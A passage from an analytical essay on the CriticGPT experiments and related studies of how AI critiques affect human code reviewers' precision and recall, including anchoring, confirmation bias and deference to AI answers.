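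Running a critic several times and combining its findings can adjust the trade-off without a reward model. *PROBE* ran Muse Spark 1.3 five times and GPT‑5.6 Luna ten times on the same code. On average, a Muse Spark run repeated only 63% of another run's findings, and a Luna run repeated 57%. Keeping every finding that any Muse Spark run reported raised recall from an average of 15.9% for one run to 26.7%. Keeping only the findings that all ten Luna runs reported raised precision from 7.0% for one run to 10.5%. Requiring a finding to appear in an intermediate number of runs gives results in between.

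Precision in that test is the share of findings that match bugs maintainers later fixed. AI judges confirmed 84% of a sample of the other findings as real bugs, so the gain from repetition may come partly from selecting bugs maintainers care about, not only from removing false ones.

### The critic-only frontier

McAleese and colleagues compared the critics on detected bugs, measuring how comprehensive their critiques were and how many spurious claims they made. With search, CriticGPT's four length settings form a curve, from short critiques with few spurious claims to longer ones that miss less but make more of them. This curve is the frontier, the best combinations of the two measures that the tested critics achieved without human help. Because raters scored spurious claims for each critique as a whole, the curve doesn't show how much precision per comment falls as critiques get longer.

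Without search, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than plain ChatGPT prompted to write critiques, although it was much more precise. The researchers suggest this was because training had made CriticGPT more conservative and because ChatGPT had received more training overall. To check the second explanation, they trained a version of ChatGPT on a smaller scale, similar to CriticGPT's. CriticGPT without search had higher precision and recall than this version. So training on critiques had produced a better critic, and the production version of ChatGPT's extra training had hidden part of the improvement.

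The researchers also applied the search to ChatGPT, using the same reward model. Its critiques became more comprehensive but never reached high precision, and its settings covered less of the frontier than CriticGPT's. One likely reason is that ChatGPT wrote longer critiques to begin with. Its four settings averaged 4, 5, 6 and 7 quoted passages, so its shortest setting was as long as CriticGPT's standard one. CriticGPT's training gave the search precise critiques to extend. The search can choose only among critiques the model writes, so if all 28 candidates contain a nitpick, even a perfect reward model can't choose a clean one.

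The search generally helped on inserted bugs too. Critics with search caught more of them than the same critics without it, and wrote more comprehensive critiques of the bugs they detected. This matters because most of the critiques used to train the reward model were of code with inserted bugs, and the search might have helped only on that kind of code.

The frontier does not show which setting is best for training ChatGPT. To find out, OpenAI would have had to collect ratings and train a model separately for each setting, which the researchers considered too expensive.

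### What it means to lie beyond the curve

A frontier between precision and recall describes only the critics tested, and a better critic can move it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that GPT‑5.1‑Codex, with access to the whole repository, improved on GPT‑5 in both precision and recall, while written instructions moved the reviewers along their curves, trading precision against recall.

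A system can write more comments and still be more precise. In the *OpenCodeReview* test, OpenAI's Codex, using GPT‑5.5, wrote 266 comments with a precision of 27.8% and a recall of 4.9%. The researchers' own tool, using the same model, wrote 728 comments and did better on both measures, with a precision of 32.1% and a recall of 15.5%.

The same comparison applies to a team of a person and a critic. Suppose a critic has two settings, with these invented results:

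| Reviewer | Comprehensive critiques | Critiques with a spurious comment |
|---|---|---|
| Critic, short setting | 50% | 20% |
| Critic, medium setting | 62% | 35% |
| Team 1 | 62% | 25% |
| Team 2 | 50% | 20% |
| Team 3 | 52% | 25% |

Team 1 lies beyond the curve because it is as comprehensive as the medium setting and makes fewer spurious comments. Team 2 also makes far fewer spurious comments than the medium setting, but it is no improvement on the critic alone, which can do equally well on its short setting without taking anyone's time.

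Team 3 lies inside the curve, although neither the short nor the medium setting alone beats it on both measures. If the critic uses the short setting for a random two thirds of the programs and the medium setting for the rest, 54% of its critiques will be comprehensive and 25% will contain a spurious comment. Team 3 makes spurious comments just as often and is less comprehensive.

Comparing a team with a single setting of the critic therefore can't show whether the person's work was worthwhile. A person who edits a critique may make it more precise just by shortening it, and lowering the length modifier does the same. To improve on the critic's curve, the person has to identify false comments better than the reward model does, or point out real bugs that the critic missed.

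## What teams of people and CriticGPT achieved

Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques removed false and trivial comments more selectively than the search procedure did when it produced shorter critiques. They did not measurably increase the share of critiques that covered every severe problem.

### How the teams worked

McAleese and colleagues compared four kinds of reviewer: contractors alone, contractors with CriticGPT, CriticGPT alone, and ChatGPT prompted to write critiques. In the teams, contractors edited a critique that CriticGPT had written using the search. They often kept or deleted its comments, and less often reworded them or added new ones. A team's critique therefore consisted mostly of the CriticGPT comments that the contractor had kept.

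In the "/safedir" critique, a contractor might keep the warning about directories with similar names and delete the complaint that the function opens files only for reading. That would remove a nitpick without losing a bug. The function also returns nothing when the requested file doesn't exist, so a program that tries to read from the result will crash later. CriticGPT didn't mention this, so a contractor would have had to notice the problem and write a new comment to add it.

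The raters did not know who had written each critique, but they may sometimes have guessed, because people working alone wrote fewer comments than the critics did.

That difference in length also helps explain why people did poorly without help. CriticGPT and ChatGPT both caught many more inserted bugs than unaided contractors did. After reading some of the human critiques, the researchers attributed most of the gap to three causes. The largest was that people wrote shorter reviews. The next was missing knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and the third was the difficulty of some bugs. A form that opens with a full list of comments makes up for short reviews before the contractor adds anything.

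### More complete than people, cleaner than the critic

Contractors with CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than contractors alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT alone. Their rate of false and trivial comments was between that of contractors alone and that of CriticGPT alone.

| Reviewer | Comprehensive critiques | Critiques with a hallucinated bug or nitpick |
|---|---|---|
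| Person alone | Far fewer than the team | Fewest |
| Team | About as many as CriticGPT | More than a person, fewer than CriticGPT |
| CriticGPT alone | About as many as the team | More than the team, fewer than ChatGPT |
| ChatGPT alone | Fewer than CriticGPT | Most |

Teams also did better than CriticGPT when the researchers counted only hallucinated bugs, not nitpicks, so the contractors did more than remove trivial remarks. Even so, McAleese and colleagues describe the remaining rates of nitpicks and hallucinated bugs as quite high.

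The differences between reviewers were moderate. On detected bugs, reviewers' scores spanned roughly 150 Elo points for comprehensiveness and 120 for avoiding false and trivial comments. By the Elo formula, the highest-scoring reviewer on each measure would beat the lowest-scoring one in about 70% of comparisons for comprehensiveness and about 67% for avoiding false and trivial comments.

The teams' failure to improve on CriticGPT can't be explained by a lack of problems left to find. Depending on the model and whether it used the search, a critic working alone wrote comprehensive critiques for roughly 45% to 70% of the detected bugs. Raters therefore thought that even the best critic had left out a severe problem in about three critiques out of ten.

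Most of the evidence about teams comes from detected bugs, which are mistakes that ChatGPT made itself and an earlier rater caught. The charts of comprehensiveness and false comments include teams for both detected and inserted bugs. But the researchers discuss the teams' results in connection with detected bugs, and their frontier and preference comparisons use only detected bugs. They used inserted bugs mainly to compare critics with unaided people.

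The contractors should have had a good chance to contribute on detected bugs, because a person had already noticed every one of them. If people add little to a critic's findings on these bugs, they may add even less on mistakes that human raters usually miss. The experiment didn't test this, since neither set includes those mistakes.

The paper's abstract describes teams and critics as catching "similar numbers of bugs", but the published comparison of teams uses comprehensiveness, not a count of bugs. Suppose a program has three severe bugs, and CriticGPT names one and a contractor adds another. Recall doubles from one third to two thirds, but the critique still isn't comprehensive because it omits the third bug. A measure based only on whether anything severe is missing can hide such a gain. The programs in the experiment were short, so this may not have happened often.

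How much a critic helps also depends on who is using it. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a 2025 study of AI help for human raters, found that the help stopped being useful once the raters had improved with practice. More expert programmers might therefore have gained less from CriticGPT than OpenAI's contractors did. OpenAI's experiment can't show whether such programmers would have added more bugs to CriticGPT's list.

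### Passing the frontier without finding more

McAleese and colleagues report that teams "do not increase comprehensiveness" but do "move beyond the model-only Pareto frontier", the curve formed by the critic's different length settings. Both can be true because a team can move beyond this curve by making fewer false comments than an equally comprehensive critic.

A lower rate of false comments would not by itself show that the contractors had used good judgement. Suppose a critique has four comments, each with an independent 15% chance of being false or trivial. About 48% of such critiques will contain at least one bad comment. Deleting one comment at random from each critique, without reading the code, lowers the figure to 39%.

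However, if only one of the four comments names a particular bug, deleting a comment at random loses that bug a quarter of the time. The teams' critiques stayed about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's, so the contractors must have either deleted selectively or replaced lost findings with their own. Selective deletion is more likely, because they seldom added comments.

CriticGPT could also make fewer false comments on its own when set to write shorter critiques, but it then missed more problems. The contractors avoided most of that loss, which suggests that they could recognize some false comments that the reward model had let through. Being able to run the code may have helped them, since they could test claims that CriticGPT could not check by reading alone.

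Later critics can do such checks themselves. OpenAI's newer code reviewer can run code and search the whole repository. CriticGPT, whose frontier the teams passed in 2024, had neither of these tools, which its human partners might use to reject a false comment.

### Which critiques readers preferred

Raters also chose between critiques of the same code based on overall quality. McAleese and colleagues published three of these comparisons, all on detected bugs. They reported 69% confidence intervals, which extend about one standard error on either side of the estimate. The 95% intervals, calculated here from the published ones, are nearly twice as wide.

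| Comparison | Preference for the first | 69% interval | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over a person alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% | 58.4–67.2% |
| Team over a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% | 55.8–65.0% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% | 56.7–68.7% |

OpenAI announced that people with CriticGPT's help outperform people without it 60% of the time. A preference of 50% would mean no difference, so this is a clear but modest advantage. It does not show that the person improved CriticGPT's work, because CriticGPT alone did at least as well against people working without it.

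The summary of preferences has no direct comparison between teams and CriticGPT alone, but the Elo formula can give an indirect estimate. CriticGPT won 62.8% of comparisons with unaided people, which corresponds to a lead of about 91 points. Teams won 60.4%, which corresponds to about 73. CriticGPT would then lead the teams by 18 points, enough to win about 52.5% of direct comparisons. If the errors in the two figures are independent, the estimate could be anywhere from about 46% to 59%.

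The indirect estimate could also be wrong in a way that more data wouldn't correct. A team's critique shares most of its text with the critique it started from. Suppose CriticGPT writes four comments, one of them false, and the contractor deletes the false one. A rater who saw the two versions side by side would probably choose the team's. A rater comparing either version with an unaided person's two-comment critique might choose the longer critique both times. The two versions would then get the same score against unaided people, although the team's is clearly better.

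Teams were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT and made fewer false comments, so it is a little surprising that raters didn't prefer them more often. Sampling error could explain this. Raters also often disagreed about which critique was better overall, and some may not have recognized false comments or cared much about them. Overall preference is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of editing than the answers to the separate questions about missed and invented problems.

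### Why finding no difference does not prove equality

There is too little preference data to tell whether adding a person makes CriticGPT's critiques better or worse. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unaided people 2.4 percentage points more often than they preferred the team's. If the errors in the two figures are independent, the 95% interval for that gap runs from about 4 points in the team's favour to 9 points in CriticGPT's. The data are compatible with the person making the critiques noticeably worse, making them somewhat better, or making no difference.

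To show that two reviewers are practically equal, researchers first have to choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant. The interval for the difference must then lie entirely within that margin. If differences of up to 3 points didn't matter, the interval would have to fit between −3 and +3, so an interval from −4 to +9 wouldn't show that the reviewers are practically equal.

The published intervals are about as wide as those from 450 independent comparisons with each kind of reviewer. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2.4 points would require about 6,400 comparisons for each. Having both kinds of reviewer critique the same programs could reduce that number, because differences between programs would partly cancel out.

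The result for comprehensiveness needs the same caution. Suppose researchers rated 450 of the critic's critiques and 450 of the team's, and found that 65% of each were comprehensive. The 95% interval for the difference would extend about 6 points either side of zero. A team whose true rate was 70% could easily produce this result by chance. That improvement would be useful because the person would have completed one in seven of the critiques that the critic left incomplete.

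In the experiment, giving an unaided person the critic's list substantially improved recall, but contractors' edits to the list brought no detectable gain. The results leave open whether contractors added a few important bugs to the list or lost a few by deleting correct comments.

### Second looks at "flawless" answers

CriticGPT also helped people find faults in work that human raters had already approved. The researchers took a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless" and had CriticGPT write a critique of each answer, without the search. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor judged that CriticGPT had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Most of the tasks did not involve code, although CriticGPT was trained mainly on code.

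A second rating would have lowered some scores even without a critic, because raters disagree. In a separate test, different contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without seeing critiques and gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of them.

The difference between 24% and 6% doesn't measure how much a critique improves a person's judgement, because the researchers selected the two groups of answers differently. The 24% applies only to answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6% comes from "flawless" answers chosen without that condition. If CriticGPT detects problems better than chance, the answers it flags will contain more faults than average, and reviewers would downgrade more of them even without seeing the critiques.

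The number of faults the procedure finds depends on how often CriticGPT reports a problem. The downgrades would amount to 12% of all "flawless" answers if it reported a problem in half of them, but only 6% if it did so in a quarter, which is the same share that second raters downgraded without help.

The comparison is more useful for deciding how to allocate reviewers' time. Reviewers would downgrade about 24 of a hundred answers that CriticGPT had objected to, compared with 6 in a hundred ordinary second ratings. A manager whose team had time for only a hundred reviews would have good reason to let the critic choose the answers.

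Some contractors would have to review the chosen answers without the critiques to separate the effect of CriticGPT's selection from the help its critiques gave. If they downgraded about 20% of the answers, most of the benefit would come from the selection. If they downgraded about 6%, it would come mainly from the critiques pointing out the fault, which would make a stronger case for showing critiques to raters.

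Some of the downgrades may also have been mistakes, so not every additional downgrade can be counted as a caught error. These answers had no reference bug, so a contractor could have lowered a deserved rating after reading a confident but false critique. OpenAI acknowledges that these contractors, whom it calls trainers, sometimes label answers wrongly after seeing a hallucinated problem.

In the other 76% of cases, the contractor found no problem that substantially lowered the rating. CriticGPT may have invented the problem or raised a trivial one, or the contractor may have wrongly dismissed a real fault. The researchers could find substantial problems more often by using the reward model to choose which answers people review first. Answers whose critiques scored highly were more likely to contain a real problem, and those critiques contained hallucinated problems less often.

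### Choosing the working solution

Most of the CriticGPT research assumes that people who see more of an answer's faults will rate it more accurately. McAleese and colleagues tested this directly with difficult programming-competition problems, where tests can establish whether a solution works. They had ChatGPT attempt each problem many times, then paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed. A critic wrote a critique of each, and contractors, who could not run the code, had 20 minutes to pick the working solution.

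Contractors who saw the critiques chose correctly slightly more often, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

This task shows why a critic needs both precision and recall to improve a decision. Suppose the critic makes a serious complaint about the failing solution with probability a, and about the working one with probability b. A person who can't check the complaints rejects whichever solution draws one, and guesses if both or neither do. If the two complaints are independent, that person chooses correctly with probability

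1/2 + (a − b)/2

If a critic objects to 70% of failing solutions and 60% of working ones, a person who follows its verdicts will be right only 55% of the time. Finding more real faults doesn't help if the critic invents equally many serious faults in good solutions. A person who can recognize the invented faults does better than the formula predicts, but recognizing them was hard in 20 minutes without running anything.

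The researchers suspect that the way they made the pairs put their critic at a disadvantage. Problems hard enough to challenge the contractors were also hard for ChatGPT, which needed many attempts to produce one working solution, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique. If ChatGPT solved a problem only once in a hundred tries, a similar model would have to spot in one reading an error that ChatGPT nearly always made in some form.

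The critic was also an early one, about the size of GPT‑4, and it didn't use the search. The contractors had less than half the time they typically spent on a critique in the team experiment, and they had to choose a solution instead of editing a list. Any of these differences might explain why the critic's help had so little effect here, though it had clearly improved people's critiques. The result is still a reason for caution, because a more comprehensive critique is useful for training only if it leads someone to a better rating.

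The contractors' accuracy fell sharply as the problems became harder, so there was room for a better critic to help. McAleese and colleagues expected a sufficiently capable critic to provide a measurable benefit on the same test.

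## Why editing a critic's list removes false comments but adds few bugs

A reviewer can delete a false comment after checking one claim about a particular piece of code, but to add a missed bug to the list, they have to find a problem that no comment points to. Contractors in the CriticGPT experiment mostly kept or deleted comments and seldom added any. This pattern raises precision but leaves recall where it was.

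### A model of editing

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A program contains N bugs. A critic writes T true comments, each naming a different bug, and F false ones, which here include nitpicks. A reviewer keeps a share a of the true comments and a share b of the false ones, then adds A true comments about bugs that the critic missed. For the edited critique,

precision = (aT + A) / (aT + A + bF)

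recall = (aT + A) / N

Suppose a program has 10 bugs and the critic writes 6 true comments and 6 false ones, so its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 0.6. The reviewer keeps 5 of the true comments and 2 of the false ones, and adds a comment on 1 bug the critic missed. The edited critique has 8 comments, 6 of them true. Precision rises to 0.75, but recall is still 0.6, because the added comment only makes up for the true one the reviewer deleted by mistake.

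Suppose a reviewer only deletes comments, keeping a fraction a of the true ones and b of the false ones. This multiplies the ratio of true to false comments by a/b, so precision rises whenever a is greater than b. In the example, a is 5/6 and b is 1/3, so the ratio goes from 6:6 to 5:2. Even a poor judge who keeps 70% of the true comments and 60% of the false ones raises precision from 0.5 to 0.54. But recall drops from 0.6 to 0.42, and deleting comments can never raise it.

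Recall rises only if A is greater than (1 − a)T, the number of true comments that the reviewer deletes. The critic in the example missed 4 bugs, so a reviewer who deletes 1 true comment has to find 1 of those 4 to keep recall the same.

Reviewers often know things about a project that help them delete false comments. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that AI comments can be incorrect because the AI lacks unwritten project knowledge, or code and documents outside the change under review. A reviewer who knows that another part of the program already validates an input can dismiss a comment about missing validation in seconds. The same knowledge could reveal a bug, but only if the reviewer thinks to apply it in the right place.

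Some designers of AI reviewers have also separated the two jobs. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) describes a system for reviewing scientific papers in which one process revises existing criticisms to control unsupported ones, and another searches for issues the review missed. In the system's high-recall state, 96.3% of the concerns still needed to be supported, narrowed or rejected.

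### What independent searching would add

If a critic finds 60% of the bugs and a person finds 30%, and the two search independently, the person will also find 30% of the bugs the critic missed. Pooling their findings then gives a recall of 1 − 0.4 × 0.7, or 72%. A team that only matches the critic's 60% falls 12 percentage points short of that benchmark.

Part of the loss may come from overlap, because some bugs are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone. Suppose half the bugs are easy. The critic finds 90% of the easy bugs and 30% of the hard ones, while the person finds 50% and 10%. Their averages are still 60% and 30%, but together they find 95% of the easy bugs and 37% of the hard ones, or 66% overall. The person therefore adds 6 percentage points to the critic's 60%, half of the 12 points they would add if all the bugs were equally hard to find.

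The person may also delete true comments, or search less after reading the critic's list. The table shows how much each would worsen the results in the same invented case.

| How the person works | Team's recall |
|---|---|
| Searches independently and deletes no true comments | 72% |
| Finds mostly the same easy bugs as the critic | 66% |
| Searches half as effectively as when alone | 66% |
| Deletes one in six of the critic's true comments | 62% |
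| Stops searching and deletes no true comments | 60% |
| Finds the same easy bugs, searches half as effectively and deletes one in six true comments | 53% |

Overlap and half-hearted searching give the same recall, so you can't tell from a team's recall which one occurred. A person could also search as hard as ever, delete an occasional true comment, and end up with 62% recall. The CriticGPT experiment was too small to distinguish 62% from 60%.

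Evidence from scientific reviewing suggests that people's and critics' comments need not overlap much. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) compared where human and AI reviewers had commented on the same papers. Both had commented on about 23% of the paragraphs that drew a comment from either. Human reviewers also raised an average of nine concerns per paper that no AI system had raised, about matters such as scope, novelty and motivation.

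That overlap is low, but close to what chance would produce in the invented case. Two independent searchers who found 60% and 30% of the bugs would share 18 of every 72 bugs found, or 25%. The study also counted paragraphs that drew comments, and some of those comments may have been wrong. A reviewer also has little to say about the novelty of a short Python function. Still, the same work shows that pooling can help. GPT‑5.5, the best single model, caught 71.6% of the errors that the researchers had inserted into papers. All the models together, none of which had started from another's list, caught 83.3%.

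### A direct test with GPT‑4

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest direct test of how a supplied critique affects what a reviewer finds. The critic was the GPT‑4 version of ChatGPT, which is now several generations old. The study analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience. The code came from six small projects, each in Java and Python versions, and the longest program had 528 lines.

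The researchers injected 48 issues into the twelve programs. About three quarters of the Java issues and two thirds of the Python ones were problems such as duplicated code, overlong methods or documentation that didn't match the program. The rest were functional bugs, such as a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16.

Developers wrote a third of the reviews from scratch and started another third from a review by ChatGPT. For the remaining third, the researchers wrote a review that named every injected issue, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers that an AI had generated it. Developers could delete, reword or add comments, and could run the programs and their tests.

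| | No review supplied | ChatGPT's review supplied | Complete review supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues kept (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Injected issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Total time in minutes (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Total time in minutes (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |

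ChatGPT's reviews named 42% of the injected issues on average. Developers who started from them finished with a median of 50%, exactly what developers achieved without help. They kept an average of 89% of ChatGPT's issues. (The counts in the table give 81%. The higher figure is presumably an average of each review's percentage, in which short lists count as much as long ones.)

ChatGPT's help made the final reviews longer, but mainly by adding minor issues. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The injected issues averaged 2.2, other issues that people found by themselves averaged 1.8, and other issues that ChatGPT raised averaged 1.6. The raters' agreement was only fair, so the difference between 1.8 and 1.6 may not mean much. ChatGPT's reviews didn't save time either. Developers who had them took longer on average, although the difference was not statistically significant.

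Tufano and colleagues treated a kept comment as one the developer considered valid, and they did not measure how many comments were false. Their experiment therefore provides evidence about recall but does not test the gain in precision.

Its estimate for recall is also imprecise, and the researchers warn that the study may have been too small. Their regression found that ChatGPT's review had almost exactly zero effect on the odds of finding an injected issue, but the standard error implies a 95% interval from about half to about twice the odds without it. A developer who would find 50% of the issues alone could therefore find anywhere from about 33% to 66% with ChatGPT's help.

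If the developers had searched independently, the combined figure would have been 1 − 0.58 × 0.5, or 71%, just outside that range. The comparison is rough because 42% is a mean and 50% is a median. The range is also probably too narrow, since it treats issues in the same review as independent. Even so, the developers seem to have added less than independent searchers would.

Overlap could explain the whole shortfall only if unaided developers found nearly every injected issue that ChatGPT found. That seems unlikely, because developers without help commented on 484 distinct lines and those with ChatGPT's reviews on 371, with at most 190 lines in common. But most of those comments concerned other issues, and the overlap may have been greater for the injected ones.

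When developers started with ChatGPT's reviews, they probably lost little recall by deleting correct comments. When they started with a complete list of the injected issues, they kept nearly every comment, even though the list appeared to be written by AI. Deletions could still have lowered recall more with ChatGPT's reviews if ChatGPT described the same issues less convincingly than the researchers did.

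A complete list didn't stop people from searching either. Developers who had one reported 5.6 further issues. Those without help reported 7.7 issues in total. About 2 of these would have been injected issues, since the programs contained 4 on average and developers found about half. That leaves about 5.7 others, almost the same number as developers with the complete list added. Developers with ChatGPT's reviews added only 4.7 issues. They may have searched less, but the drop could also be because ChatGPT had already listed some of the issues they would have found themselves.

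Checking the complete list also takes time. Developers spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments when they had the list, compared with 12 minutes when they wrote a review from scratch. A reviewer with a fixed amount of time would have to take the extra time from reading the code. The developers in this experiment had no such limit, so the results don't show how much recall would fall.

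### Where reviewers look after reading a list

Anchoring is a reviewer's tendency to stay with the places and problems already in a supplied critique. In Tufano's experiment, each developer commented on about as many lines with a supplied review as without one, but developers who started from the same review tended to comment on the same lines, so the total number of distinct lines fell from 484 to 371. In one Java program, three unaided developers raised eight issues in places where neither of the others had commented, compared with three such issues from the three developers who had ChatGPT's review.

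This kind of anchoring does the most harm when several people review the same code, because a second reviewer is useful mainly for catching what the first missed, and a shared list makes that less likely. The effect on a single reviewer's recall is harder to predict, because the list may lead them to better or worse places to look than they would have chosen themselves.

*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* describes a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues, which found that readers with AI support looked at less of the breast, spent longer on the lesions, and made more accurate diagnoses. In the paper's own pilot study, which used chest X-rays with boxes marking suspicious areas, radiologists reached the lesions sooner but took longer overall. A narrower search is therefore weak evidence of worse detection unless someone also counts what the searchers missed.

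Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) counted missed bugs in *Primers or Reminders?*. They had 85 developers each review one of two code changes. Each change contained two bugs of one type and one of another. About half the developers saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two matching bugs. The researchers expected the comment to help developers find the other matching bug and distract them from the third bug.

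In one change, the comment was about a method that would crash if it received an empty value, which reviewers don't usually check for. Thirteen of the 21 developers who saw the comment found the other bug of this type, compared with 2 of the 17 who didn't see it. The comment had reminded them of a check they would otherwise have skipped. In the second change, the comment was about a more familiar type of bug and made no detectable difference.

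The experiment didn't clearly show the expected distraction, but could easily have missed it. In the first change, 14 of 21 developers (67%) found the unrelated bug after seeing the comment, compared with 14 of 17 (82%) without it. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.275), and the 95% interval for the odds of finding the bug with the comment runs from a tenth of the odds without it to twice those odds. A single comment from a colleague also anchors reviewers less than a list of nine does, and leaves them more time to search.

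The reminder effect could in principle raise a team's recall above the critic's, because a true comment may lead the reviewer to similar bugs elsewhere. This would happen less often with a critic that already lists every instance of each problem it finds.

Developers disagree about whether an AI's review would make them miss other problems. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025), ten developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar each reviewed two real code changes. An assistant built on OpenAI's o4‑mini presented its review of one change at the start and only answered questions about the other. One developer worried about missing other problems by concentrating on the AI's suggestions. Another guessed that a team now missing ten issues might miss two with such a tool. Most preferred to have the review at the start, particularly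 for large or unfamiliar changes. The study used interviews and observation and did not measure how many problems anyone found, so the preference may have little to do with recall.

### Believing a critic that is usually right

A supplied critique can also affect how people judge the comments already on it. Because of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs, someone who believes a critic is usually right may check its claims too leniently. In the editing model, this would raise b, the share of false comments that survive.

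In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people judge a model they know is right "most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first of two experiments, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions. The topics were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants first answered alone, then questioned a GPT‑3.5 model for as long as they liked and answered again. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

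Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from about 55% to 71%. They would have scored 75% if they had accepted the model's direct answers.

Participants could tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones to some extent. When the model's direct answer was wrong, they reached the correct answer in 72 of 192 cases and ended up with the model's answer in the other 62% or so. Judging by their overall score, they agreed with its right answers about 82% of the time. If a reviewer kept 82% of true comments and 62% of false ones, a list's precision would rise from 75% to about 80%, but the list would lose 18% of its true comments.

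The same judgement can therefore improve a list of comments even if it leads to worse answers on a question with two possible answers, where rejecting a right answer means giving a wrong one. The participants rejected more right answers than wrong ones only because the model gave three times as many right answers, so they scored below the model. If they had rejected comments on a list at the same rates, recall would have fallen but precision would have risen.

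The researchers also looked at the 72 cases in which participants had overcome the model's errors. In 40, participants had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer by probing it in different ways, or both. In another 20, the model had given the right answer during the conversation after getting it wrong beforehand. Neither of these helps much with a written critique that contains a consistent but false complaint.

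The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on similar topics. For each question, they made a first guess, read an answer and explanation by GPT‑4, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT‑4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received research questions that GPT‑4 had written to help them check its answer.

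Both groups finished at about the model's own accuracy, 73% with the research questions and 74% without. On the questions GPT‑4 got wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after doing their research. This happened even in a later group whose members earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants took support for any part of the model's explanation as support for its conclusion. A code reviewer could make the same mistake by confirming that a quoted line exists and does what the critic describes, then accepting the critic's claim that it is a bug.

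The questions were hard for people without specialist training, so their confidence may also have risen because they found misleading information or misread what they found. Everyone in the randomized experiment saw GPT‑4's answer, so the experiment cannot show that seeing it caused the misplaced confidence. A separate group of ten people did the research without any AI answer and also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT‑4's answers, and two scored lower than nearly all of those people. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but in Tufano's experiment, people who started from the same AI output also produced more similar work.

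Deference can do more harm when the model is less reliable. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged whether claims about COVID‑19 were true, before and after hearing from AI. Among those who began with mainstream beliefs, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after they consulted a single AI adviser, but rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after they followed a debate between two opposing AIs. Accuracy fell most, from 65.5% to 52.6%, when the single adviser disagreed with them, because they let it talk them out of their first opinion.

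Showing people the opposing case may reduce such errors. Half the participants in Recchia's first experiment read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it, and they did better than the others when the model was wrong. That comparison was exploratory, and overall accuracy did not differ clearly between the groups.

All these experiments tested how people judge an answer they are shown. They help explain why false comments survive editing, as they did in the CriticGPT experiment, but they don't test whether reading a critique makes people worse at finding the bugs it omits. If a critic doesn't comment on a function, a reviewer might take that as a sign that the function is correct. Confirmation bias would then reduce A as well as raise b, but neither experiment measured this.

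An earlier experiment, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, had been more encouraging: people who could consult a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suggest that many participants answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy works only when people know things the model doesn't. A reviewer who follows it can add to a critique by pointing out bugs in a familiar library, but has nothing to add where the critic knows more.

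### When the form asks about everything

Reviewers with AI help have found more real problems in a task that specifies where to look. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied claims by debt buyers in Los Angeles. A court can grant a default judgment when the person being sued does not respond, but it must first check that the claim meets certain legal requirements. The researchers trained 66 law students to check seven requirements in each case and gave about half the students an assistant built on GPT‑4.1. For each requirement, the assistant gave a verdict with quotations from the case file. Students had up to ten minutes per case.

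With the assistant, precision rose on all five requirements that at least one case failed. On the date of the last payment, for example, 57% of the students' rejections were right with help, compared with 41% without. Recall also improved. Adding up the published figures gives 67 of 89 failures caught without help and 75 with it. Six of the eight extra catches were on a single requirement, that the sum requested should match the original complaint, so the overall gain in recall may not be reliable.

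Unlike code reviewers, the students had to enter a decision on their form for every requirement, whether or not the assistant had found a problem, so they could not address only its objections and ignore the rest of the case. The assistant also quoted the evidence for its favourable verdicts, which gave students a way to catch failures it had missed. A critique of code usually covers only the suspected problems.

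Accuracy improved most, and most clearly, on requirements that involved searching many pages for a particular fact. Worledge and colleagues suggest that AI help may work best when people can verify an answer faster than they can find it. This advantage applies when someone deletes a false comment or accepts a true one, but not when they have to find a bug that the critic missed.

The difference from the CriticGPT result can't be credited to the form alone. Courts check for a short, fixed list of defects, while code can go wrong in far more ways. The published comparison between the teams and the assistant alone also covers accuracy but not recall. Teams were slightly more accurate on six of the seven requirements, but the difference was not statistically significant. The students may therefore have found more failures than they would have alone, but no more than the assistant did, as in the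 CriticGPT experiment.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

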